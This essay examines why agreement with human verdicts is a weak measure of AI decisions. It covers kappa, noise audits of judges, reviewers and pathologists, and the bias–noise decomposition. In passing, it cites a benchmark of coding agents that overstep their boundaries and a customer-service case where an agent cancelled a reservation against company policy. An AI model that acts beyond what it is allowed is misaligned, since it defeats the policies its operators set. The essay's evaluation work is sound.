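# Why agreement with human decisions is a weak yardstick for AI when humans disagree

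## What does it mean to score an AI by its agreement with human decisions?

AI systems now make, or help make, many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether to renew a prescription or what mark an answer deserves. A common measure of how well they decide is agreement with humans. Researchers have the AI decide cases that humans have already decided, then report the share on which the verdicts match. This takes little effort and requires no theory of what a good decision is. But the score is hard to interpret when qualified people decide the same case differently, because a mismatch may mean that the AI was wrong, that the human was wrong, or that both verdicts are reasonable.

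An adjudicator is any person or system that gives a verdict on a case, such as a judge, an asylum officer, a peer reviewer, a diagnosing doctor, or an AI. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two adjudicators give the same verdict. Medical papers usually call it concordance.

Doctronic is running a pilot in Utah in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the "physician concordance rate" among the pilot's benchmarks. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 large language models grade 1,994 answers that three human annotators had also graded, and ranked the models by how closely they matched the humans. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compares its LLM judges (models that grade in place of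 humans) with human annotators in much the same way.

### What the AI's verdicts are compared with

Every such score needs a reference standard, which is the answer the evaluation treats as right. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to checking the automated tools that scan records of AI behaviour. It recommends different methods for features with an objective true value, such as whether a tool call succeeded, and subjective ones, such as harmfulness or tone. For objective features, it recommends accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, and related measures. For subjective features, it recommends several human raters, whose ratings the evaluator can combine by majority vote. The result is a majority label, the verdict that most panel members gave when they decided independently.

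Many decisions have a correct answer that the evaluator can't check directly. In diagnosis, for example, the evaluator often has only a doctor's opinion of what illness the patient has. If that opinion is the reference standard, "accuracy" only measures agreement with the doctor. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, makes this point about a study of 102,059 virtual primary care encounters. Clinicians picked the AI's top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9% of them, and some diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2%. But the clinicians could see the AI's output, so their choice was not an independent check on what the patient had. The review therefore treats the result as concordance "rather than unbiased diagnostic accuracy".

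The score also depends on which humans' decisions count as correct. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared the model's recommendations in 101 cases with those of a tumor board, a group of specialists from several disciplines who decide a patient's treatment together. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board in 76% of cases and with an independent specialist in 79%. The board's decision was the reference standard, which was a natural choice because every patient received the treatment the board chose. However, the comparison didn't test whether the board chose well.

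The rule for counting a match can also change the score. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The AI's recommendations were the same under both counts, but the second review could only raise the score because it applied only to mismatches.

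### Prediction, substitution and correctness

An agreement score can serve three purposes, and people who quote one do not always make clear which they have in mind.

Sometimes the question really is what a human would decide. A lawyer advising a client on an appeal wants to know how the tribunal will probably rule, whatever the best reading of the law may be. For prediction of this kind the human verdict is the right answer by definition, and the agreement rate simply is the accuracy of the forecast. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, set up their tests this way: they asked how well 11 language models could replicate the human annotations in 20 existing datasets. (The answer varied a great deal from one dataset to the next.)

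To show that an AI can stand in for a human, an evaluator also needs a baseline to compare its score with. The usual choice is the rate at which humans agree with one another on the same cases. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, reports that its LLM judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds that its LLM judges' agreement with humans falls within the range for pairs of humans, and takes this as support for using the judges to score the benchmark at scale. Han and colleagues go further with what they call a "Turing Test for judges". They group each model with the three annotators and check whether its pattern of agreement stands out from theirs. Of the 54 models, 23 passed as human-like. Four more agreed with the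 annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with one another, and Han and colleagues could not tell whether that meant better reliability or a tendency to oversimplify complex judgments. A State of Utah slide on the Doctronic pilot makes a similar comparison, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other".

The dispute is mainly about whether a high agreement score shows that the AI's verdicts are right. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters as evidence of the "accuracy of our model". The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Utah officials have said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead, Medical Economics (2026) reported. When members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension, the Utah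 Department of Commerce invited them, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), to evaluate the system by its "AI-to-physician concordance rates" and by data on how often it passed cases to a human.

In the same study, experts reviewed the cases in which the two diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. An agreement score would therefore count as AI errors many cases in which the experts thought the clinician was wrong. The AI and the clinician can also agree and both be wrong, and a review of only the mismatches would miss those cases.

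### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement has a flaw that matters for all three purposes. Two adjudicators who never read a file will still agree some of the time, and if both nearly always give the same verdict they will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement rate. $P_e$ is the agreement rate expected by chance if each adjudicator gave verdicts independently at their own usual rates. Multiplying the two adjudicators' rates for each possible verdict and adding up the products gives $P_e$. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

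Suppose two officers each decide the same 100 asylum claims. Both grant 15, each grants another 15 that the other denies, and both deny the remaining 55. Each officer has granted 30 claims and denied 70. They agree on 15 + 55 = 70 claims, so observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 for grants plus 0.7 × 0.7 for denials, or 0.58. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

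If an AI that denies every claim replaced the second officer, it would agree with the first officer on 70% of claims, because the first officer denied 70. It would also agree with the second officer on 70%.

| Compared with the first officer | Second officer | AI that denies every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 15 | 0 |
| Only the first officer grants | 15 | 30 |
| Only the other adjudicator grants | 15 | 0 |
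| Both deny | 55 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 |

The AI's raw agreement with human decisions is the same as a trained colleague's. The best argument for reporting kappa is that it distinguishes the two, because an adjudicator who always gives the same verdict, as the AI does, can never agree more often than chance would predict.

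The Utah figures show how much the correction can matter. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of the escalations, where the AI declined to renew. If that 69% holds for everything the AI declined, and a physician's request for more information counts as a disagreement, overall agreement is about 85%. A system that approved every request would have reached about 74%. Kappa for the real system is about 0.61. These estimates are rough, and the physicians were reviewing the AI's recommendations instead of deciding from scratch, which probably raised agreement.

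Kappa can also reverse a ranking based on percent agreement. In the radiotherapy study, ChatGPT-4 agreed more often with the specialist (79%) than with the tumor board (76%), but its kappa was lower with the specialist (0.583) than with the board (0.606). The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about one half with the specialist and two fifths with the board.

### How common each verdict is

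Because $P_e$ depends on how often each verdict occurs, kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the people deciding them. Suppose two officers each reach the correct verdict on 90% of claims, and their errors are independent and equally likely on deserving and undeserving claims. They will agree on 82% of claims whatever the mix. But their kappa will be 0.64 if half the claims deserve a grant, 0.53 if one in five does, and 0.25 if one in twenty does, even though the officers are equally skilled in all three situations.

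When one verdict is very rare, kappa can fall below zero even though raw agreement is almost perfect. If two annotators each flag one case in a hundred, but not the same one, they agree on 98 cases and their kappa is −0.01. Something similar happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where one LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that the coding agents seldom committed. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests language models with adversarial prompts, warns of the same problem and cites Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described it in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

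Calling high agreement with a low kappa a "paradox" may be too generous to the adjudicators. When only one claim in twenty deserves a grant, the two officers each grant about 14 claims in 100, and only four or five of those deserve it. Their 82% agreement consists mostly of easy denials, and a kappa of 0.25 is a fair sign that they do not reliably pick out the same deserving claims. But kappa also falls when the sample has too few positive cases to show anything, and a reader cannot tell from kappa alone which situation applies.

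Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studied chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, chose kappa because most verdicts were likely to be negative. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because its validation sets were deliberately imbalanced. It reported raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

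The alternatives have drawbacks. With two possible verdicts, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals $2P_o - 1$. In the asylum example, the two officers score 0.40, and so does the AI that denies everything. AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the pair's average grant rate. The officers then score 0.48 and the AI scores 0.60. AC1 holds up when one verdict dominates, but here it ranks an AI that never opens a file above a trained officer.

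Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when the case mix is balanced. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement rate of 0.83 between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. Its example of the effect of one dominant category is a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Those two numbers imply chance agreement of about 0.51. If the ratings were yes-or-no, an even split would have given chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of about 0.60, so skew would explain little of the gap. With more than two categories, the review's explanation could be right.

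All this makes it hard to attach fixed adjectives to kappa values, and researchers don't agree on the adjectives. Han and colleagues use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *AdversaBench* describes roughly the same range as "moderate".

### Who is right

Kappa treats the two adjudicators symmetrically, and swapping the officers in the asylum example leaves every number the same. Suppose someone later established the correct verdict on all 100 claims and found that the first officer had always been right. The second officer's accuracy would then be 70%, with 15 people wrongly refused and 15 wrongly accepted. If the second officer had always been right instead, the first officer's accuracy would be 70%. Kappa is 0.29 in both cases. An AI that copied the second officer perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with that officer and 0.29 with the first, but it would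 be wrong on 30 claims in the first case and on none in the second.

The 55 shared denials may not be correct either. If both officers relied on the same outdated report about conditions in some country, kappa counts their shared mistakes as successful agreement. Its correction for chance removes only the matches expected from each side's overall rates. Bavaresco and colleagues note, as a limitation of their own work, that human annotators and language models may look aligned simply because similar biases affect both, so the humans' reliability may need checking too.

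## How much do human adjudicators disagree about the same case?

The most direct way to measure disagreement is a noise audit, in which several adjudicators independently decide the same cases, so differences between cases cannot explain differences in their verdicts. Noise audits are rare because several people must do the same work, so much of the research on courts compares judges who decided different cases. Those comparisons are weaker evidence and can overstate or understate disagreement.

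### Two committees for one paper

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has run two noise audits of its own peer review. Cortes and Lawrence organized the first as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, without telling the committees, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In both years, each committee ran the whole process, from the first reviews through the authors' replies to the decision to accept or reject.

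| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees agreed on about three papers in four, but mostly because both rejected so many. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with the roughly three quarters it would have rejected if both had accepted papers at random.

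*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the disagreement rate of 19% to 33% in 2014 and 20% to 26% in 2021. Because these intervals overlap, the two experiments can't show whether reviewing became more or less consistent as the conference grew. The 2021 figure also depends on how 118 papers withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews are counted. Beygelzimer and colleagues count them as papers without disagreement, although neither committee reached a verdict on them. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

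Some of the splits were close calls. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend a verdict, had marked which of their recommendations could go either way. Counting a split as agreement whenever reversing a marked recommendation would have resolved it lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

Disagreement was worse for rarer verdicts. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the conference's featured presentations, with only three papers on both lists. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, again with three in common. The committees' raw agreement on ethics flags was about 96%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11.

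Cortes and Lawrence trace the splits to individual reviewers' opinions. Their model divides each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ as all its reviewers see it, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general tendency to score high or low, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. In about 6,000 scores, the three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Excluding differences in how generously reviewers score, about half of the variation came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

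Even that may be optimistic, because the model predicts more agreement between the two committees than was observed. Its variances imply a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, which Cortes and Lawrence find consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores. But an average of three reviewers' scores should be steadier than a single score, and under the model two such averages would correlate at about 0.75. The gap may exist because reviewers of the same paper discuss it and move toward one another, and the model counts that convergence as shared perception of quality. Huang describes this problem in a similar model.

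The higher-scoring papers may not have been better, either. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of the 414 accepted papers and their citations. Scores and citations did correlate among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

Other evidence on conferences is less direct. Huang used 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine learning conference. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, below the actual 26.6%, so the ICLR figures are probably somewhat low.

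*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a simpler measure, taken from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. It compares two papers using one review of each, then compares them again using a second review of each. When the first comparison favored one paper, the second favored the same paper 61.0% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%. Different people usually reviewed the two papers, so part of the inconsistency comes from comparing a strict reviewer's assessment of one paper with a lenient reviewer's assessment of the other. Reviewers who each ranked both papers would probably agree more often.

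### Fifty judges and the same defendants

In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, measured how much their sentences differed for the same defendants. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) report the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. Fifty judges each received five presentence reports (probation officers' files on convicted defendants) a week for six weeks. The first 20 reports described real defendants under altered names, whom the organizers had chosen as broadly typical of the circuit's work. Each judge returned a sentence for every defendant except any they had sentenced in real life.

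In the first case, which involved extortion, the sentences ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave no more than 8 years and a $20,000 fine, so the spread wasn't due to just a few unusual judges. Sentences for a bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years, and those for a defendant who had transported stolen securities ranged from one year of probation to three years in prison.

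In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. In the other four, they all chose prison. After Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, the remaining judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and they may have decided less carefully than they would in court. To address this, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at how judges with more than five years on the federal bench sentenced eight cases involving offenses that nearly all the judges handled often. These judges' sentences varied about as much as the full group's. Partridge and Eldridge also point out that in real courts different probation officers write the reports, which probably adds variation that the experiment removed. But stated sentences exaggerate differences in time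 served. In the extortion case, the time before the defendant could be paroled ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

Almost all of the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained when. Research that compares judges' average sentences can therefore miss disagreement, because two judges with identical averages can still disagree about most defendants.

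### Pathologists and the same biopsy

Pathologists disagree even about physical specimens. *PLOS Medicine*'s year-end editorial, *Progress in Medicine* (2015), highlights a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues of how pathologists read breast biopsies. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, give the overall rate as 75.3%, close to the rate at which physicians in their own data agreed when grading AI answers to health questions. The overall rate depends on how many biopsies of each kind a study includes, so the rates for each diagnosis are more useful.

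These rates compare individual pathologists with a panel. According to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists read 240 biopsies independently and then settled on a consensus diagnosis over several meetings. When the panel's diagnosis was atypia, 48% of the individual pathologists' readings were also atypia. The rate at which two ordinary pathologists agree with each other could be higher or lower.

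### The same adjudicator on another day

Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an experiment in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of biopsies with atypia. An AI that perfectly copied a pathologist's first readings would match the second readings in only about half of the atypia cases.

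The 53% is a share of the biopsies that the same pathologist had called atypia, while the panel's 48% is a share of the biopsies that the panel called atypia. This makes the comparison too loose to show that most disagreement about atypia is within people rather than between them.

Journals can reverse themselves too. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went on to a new review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". This is weaker evidence than the biopsies because the sample is small, the second set of reviewers may have been different people, and a journal that rejects most submissions is likely to reject most of any nine.

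Some evidence suggests that judges' earlier cases affect their later decisions. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) mention research that attributes some of the variation in asylum decisions to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next. If that is right, the same judge could refuse a claim after a run of grants but grant it after a run of refusals.

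### Adjudicators with the same written rules

Giving everyone the same explicit rules does not always prevent disagreement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines AI agents that handled customer-service requests for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent canceled it even though the airline's policy did not allow it to.

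Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 transcripts. Both had the company's written policy, the full conversation, and a record of what the agent had changed in the database. They did not see any automated evaluator's verdict. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each transcript:

| Question | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
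| Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? (second round) | 74.2% | 0.31 |

The two annotators agreed least about compliance, although the written policy addressed that question most directly. After the first round, they met and decided to count an agent as compliant if the final outcome complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. Each then independently relabeled all 120 transcripts for compliance.

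Matches rose from 78 to 89, but kappa did not rise. Both annotators answered "yes" more often under the new criterion, which makes matches more likely by chance. Based on the published figures, chance agreement rose from about 49% to about 63%. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is more reliable when one verdict is much more common, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Whether the meeting helped therefore depends on which correction for chance is used.

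This is a small study, and one of its two annotators was its author. With 120 transcripts, a rough 95% interval for the second-round kappa runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Im also chose the transcripts partly to cover different patterns of disagreement among automated evaluators, so they may have been harder than usual. Still, the annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the transcripts, even though both had the policy in front of them and had just discussed how to apply it.

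Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses, although their manual, the DSM-5, lists criteria for each disorder. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in field trials covering 23 diagnoses, agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from below 0.20 to 0.79. For major depression, it was 0.28.

### Judges who hear similar cases

When a court assigns cases at random, each judge should get roughly the same mix of cases, so a large difference between two judges' records is hard to explain by their caseloads. Studies of these courts can examine decisions with real consequences, which the 1974 experiment could not.

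The difference between two judges' grant rates shows only the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree. Suppose one judge grants 40% of claims and another grants 30%, from comparable caseloads. If both heard the same claims, they would have to disagree on at least 10% of them, but they could disagree on as many as 70%. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two sets of committees reviewed the same papers. One accepted 206 and the other accepted 195, a difference of just over one percentage point, yet they disagreed on 23% of the papers.

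The largest recent comparison of US sentences is *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research center that collects and publishes US government records. The study covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 through 2020, and compares the median prison sentences of judges at the same courthouse. TRAC found that the medians differed by 16 months or more at half of the 159 courthouses, including five where they differed by more than 60 months. At seven courthouses, there was no difference.

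By then federal judges had sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range for each case. The guidelines narrowed the differences between judges' average sentences but did not remove them. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to chance. Each judge sentenced an average of about 345 people, for offenses of very different gravity, and a courthouse with many judges will tend to have a wide range of medians even if the judges all think alike. Some courts also do not assign all their cases at random.

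### Asylum grant rates

The best-known work on disagreement among asylum judges is *Refugee Roulette* by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, published as a law review article in 2007 and a book in 2009. In its US data, according to Raman and colleagues, women judges granted asylum 44% more often than men. Judges who had worked at a nonprofit or a private immigration law firm were also more likely to grant it. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found variation between judges even after controlling for the court and the type of case. Women were again more likely to grant asylum, as were judges with more than three and a half years in office.

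Each US immigration court assigns cases to its judges at random, so these differences are good evidence that the judge affects the outcome. They don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same applicant, because no two judges decided the same claim.

Raman and colleagues tried to fill that gap with records of nearly 6 million immigration court proceedings. They treated cases as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the same court had decided them in the same five-year period. On average, a judge's decisions matched those of 79% of the other judges who had ruled on similar cases. Chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. The courts granted only 12.9% of claims, and two judges who each granted 12.9% at random would match 78% of the time. The measure mostly reflects how common refusals are, and judges who grant asylum less often score as more consistent.

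According to the study, political climate and the individual judge explain 58.54% of the variability in decisions, more than the merits of the case do. That figure is the R², the share of variation in outcomes accounted for, of a statistical model that predicts each decision from two scores. One score is the judge's average consistency with other judges. The other, called partisanship, is the share of similar cases from a different political climate that had the opposite outcome. The climate counts as different if another party held the presidency or the state leaned the other way.

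Both scores use the decision that the model is supposed to predict. If a court granted exactly 10% of claims under every president, politics would make no difference. Each grant would still get a partisanship score of 0.90, because 90% of the similar cases ended in refusal, and each refusal would get a score of 0.10. A model could get every decision right from the partisanship score alone. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leak information about the outcome, but argue that the scores also carry information about politics and judges that the decision lacks.

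The judge contributes less to the result than the headline suggests. A model using only partisanship had a slightly higher R², about 59%, and a model using only the judge's consistency score was less accurate than predicting refusal in every case. The data contained nothing about the merits of the claims, so the study could not have shown that merits matter less than judges or politics. The 58.54% figure is an R², not an estimate of how often judges disagree.

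Raw grant rates are the weakest evidence of disagreement, although they produce the most dramatic numbers. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) examined 59,112 published Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022 and found that individual judges' grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%. But the overall rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012, so judges who served in different years would have had different rates even if they applied the same standard.

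Barale and colleagues caution against reading the range as a measure of unfairness. Some judges may specialize in certain kinds of claims, and the law leaves room for discretion. Canada also doesn't publish every decision, and the published ones may over-represent some judges or groups of claimants. We can't tell from the grant rate alone whether a judge who refused every claim in the dataset was unusually strict or heard unusually weak claims.

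## What are noise and bias, and which of them does an agreement score detect?

Researchers can measure how much reviewers, judges or pathologists disagree without knowing which of them is right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give a general account of such disagreement in their 2021 book *Noise*. They divide errors of judgment into bias, which is the average error of a group of verdicts, and noise, which is unwanted variation between verdicts that ought to be the same.

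Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. One team puts every shot in the same wrong place, perhaps because its rifle has a bent sight. Its shots are biased but not noisy. Another team scatters its shots around the bull's-eye, so they are noisy but centered on roughly the right place. Bias and noise affect an agreement score very differently.

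### The error equation

Suppose three adjudicators award compensation of 50, 60 and 70 for the same injury, and the correct award is 50. Their errors are 0, 10 and 20, so their bias, the average error, is 10. Their noise, measured as the average squared distance from their mean award of 60, is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or 66.7. Their mean squared error, the average squared distance from the correct award, is (0 + 100 + 400) / 3, or 166.7.

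These numbers fit together exactly, because 166.7 is 100 plus 66.7:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

To see why this always works, call the correct award $T$, each adjudicator's award $x_i$ and the average award $\bar{x}$. Each error splits into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one adjudicator:

$$x_i - T = (\bar{x} - T) + (x_i - \bar{x})$$

Squaring both sides produces the two squared parts and a cross term. The individual parts add up to zero across adjudicators, so the cross term averages to zero.

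In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. Random errors cancel out in the average, but not for the people who receive the verdicts. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of referrals for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The overall referral rate can look right while some patients have a procedure they don't need and others miss one they do.

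### What closeness to humans rewards

Now suppose an evaluator scores three AIs by their mean squared distance from the same three humans. Each AI always gives the same award.

| The AI's award | The AI's error | Mean squared distance from the humans |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 166.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 66.7 |
| 70 | 20 | 166.7 |

The AI that gives the correct award does worse than the one that is 10 too high, and no better than the one that is 20 too high. For any award $a$, the distance is:

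$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a - x_i)^2 = (a - \bar{x})^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

This formula does not include the correct award. An AI scores best by giving the humans' average award, including whatever bias they share.

The problem remains if the evaluator counts matches instead of measuring distances. Each of the three AIs exactly matches one of the three humans, so they tie. If the evaluator counts any award within 10 as a match, the AI that awards 60 matches all three humans, while the correct AI matches only two.

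An AI's verdicts can also vary. If the AI's noise is independent of the humans' noise, the expected squared distance between an AI verdict and a human verdict is:

$$(\text{AI bias} - \text{human bias})^2 + \text{AI noise}^2 + \text{human noise}^2$$

An agreement score detects noise in both the AI's and the humans' decisions, but only the difference between their biases. If an AI and a human are both 10 too high, they get the same score as a pair with no bias. The humans' noise adds the same amount to every AI's distance from their decisions, which makes all the AIs look worse without changing their ranking. The humans' bias can change the ranking by putting an AI that shares it ahead of one that doesn't.

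A fixed algorithm has no noise, so any error it makes on a case is bias. Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that an algorithm will give the same judgment every time, whatever the mood or temperature, but may itself be the product of biased human judgments. Sunstein (2022) says in *Governing by Algorithm* that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has affected the outcomes it learns to predict. A developer who picks the AI that best matches past human verdicts would not see this inherited bias in the agreement score.

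The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a share $w$ of adjudicators would decide a particular case wrongly, and count each wrong verdict as an error of 1. Bias squared is $w^2$, noise squared is $w(1-w)$, and they add up to $w$, the error rate. Two adjudicators picked at random will disagree with probability $2w(1-w)$, which is twice the squared noise. They will therefore disagree 32% of the time whether 20% or 80% of adjudicators would get the case wrong.

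### Measuring noise without the right answer

Kahneman and colleagues ask the reader to imagine seeing the targets from behind, with the bullet holes visible but not the bull's-eye. The reader can't tell which of the tightly grouped teams hit the center, but can still see which teams scattered their shots. A noise audit therefore needs no reference standard. In the compensation example, the noise is 66.7 whether the correct award is 50, 60 or 70, but the bias is 10, 0 or −10 respectively.

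Some companies have audited their own staff in this way. Nesterak reports that executives at an insurance company expected about 10% variation between their underwriters, but the audit found about 55%. An investment firm asked its analysts to value the same company from identical information, and two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, according to McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman points out that companies miss the chance for an audit when they hold case conferences, because one person usually prepares the case and the others move toward that person's view.

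Measuring bias requires an outside standard, and where none exists, researchers sometimes build one from human judgments. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe one such study of salaries at Bowling Green State University. Forty-two faculty members assigned salaries to profiles that left out gender. The researchers worked out how each member weighed qualifications and performance, applied those weights to 349 real colleagues, and compared the average result with actual pay. They found a modest sex bias, and the university adjusted some salaries. This method can detect bias in actual pay that the 42 faculty members did not share, but if they all undervalued a kind of work that women did more often, the standard would contain the same bias.

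### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split noise further, according to where the variation comes from. Level noise is variation in people's overall tendencies, as when one judge is harsher than another across all cases. Stable pattern noise comes from people's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is variation in the same person's verdicts from one time to another. Each adds to the error:

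$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{level}^2 + \text{stable pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2$$

Suppose one judge gives 2 years for a fraud and 8 for a robbery, and another gives 6 for the fraud and 4 for the robbery. Both average 5 years, so there is no level noise, yet they are 4 years apart on each case. If the second judge gave 6 and 12 years instead, the judges would still be 4 years apart on each case, but the whole difference would be level noise.

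In an example from Dlugos and colleagues, a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. This is stable pattern noise because other doctors don't share the habit. If the same doctor is rushing at the end of a late-running clinic and so tells a patient that the pain is probably a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that differences in how people react to particular cases are usually the largest source of noise. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) provides some of the best evidence on this. In that study, 208 US federal judges each sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders from seven facts about each offender. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison time. Differences in the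 judges' overall severity, or level noise, explained 21%, and differences in how the judges reacted to particular cases (interactions between judge and case) explained the other 34%.

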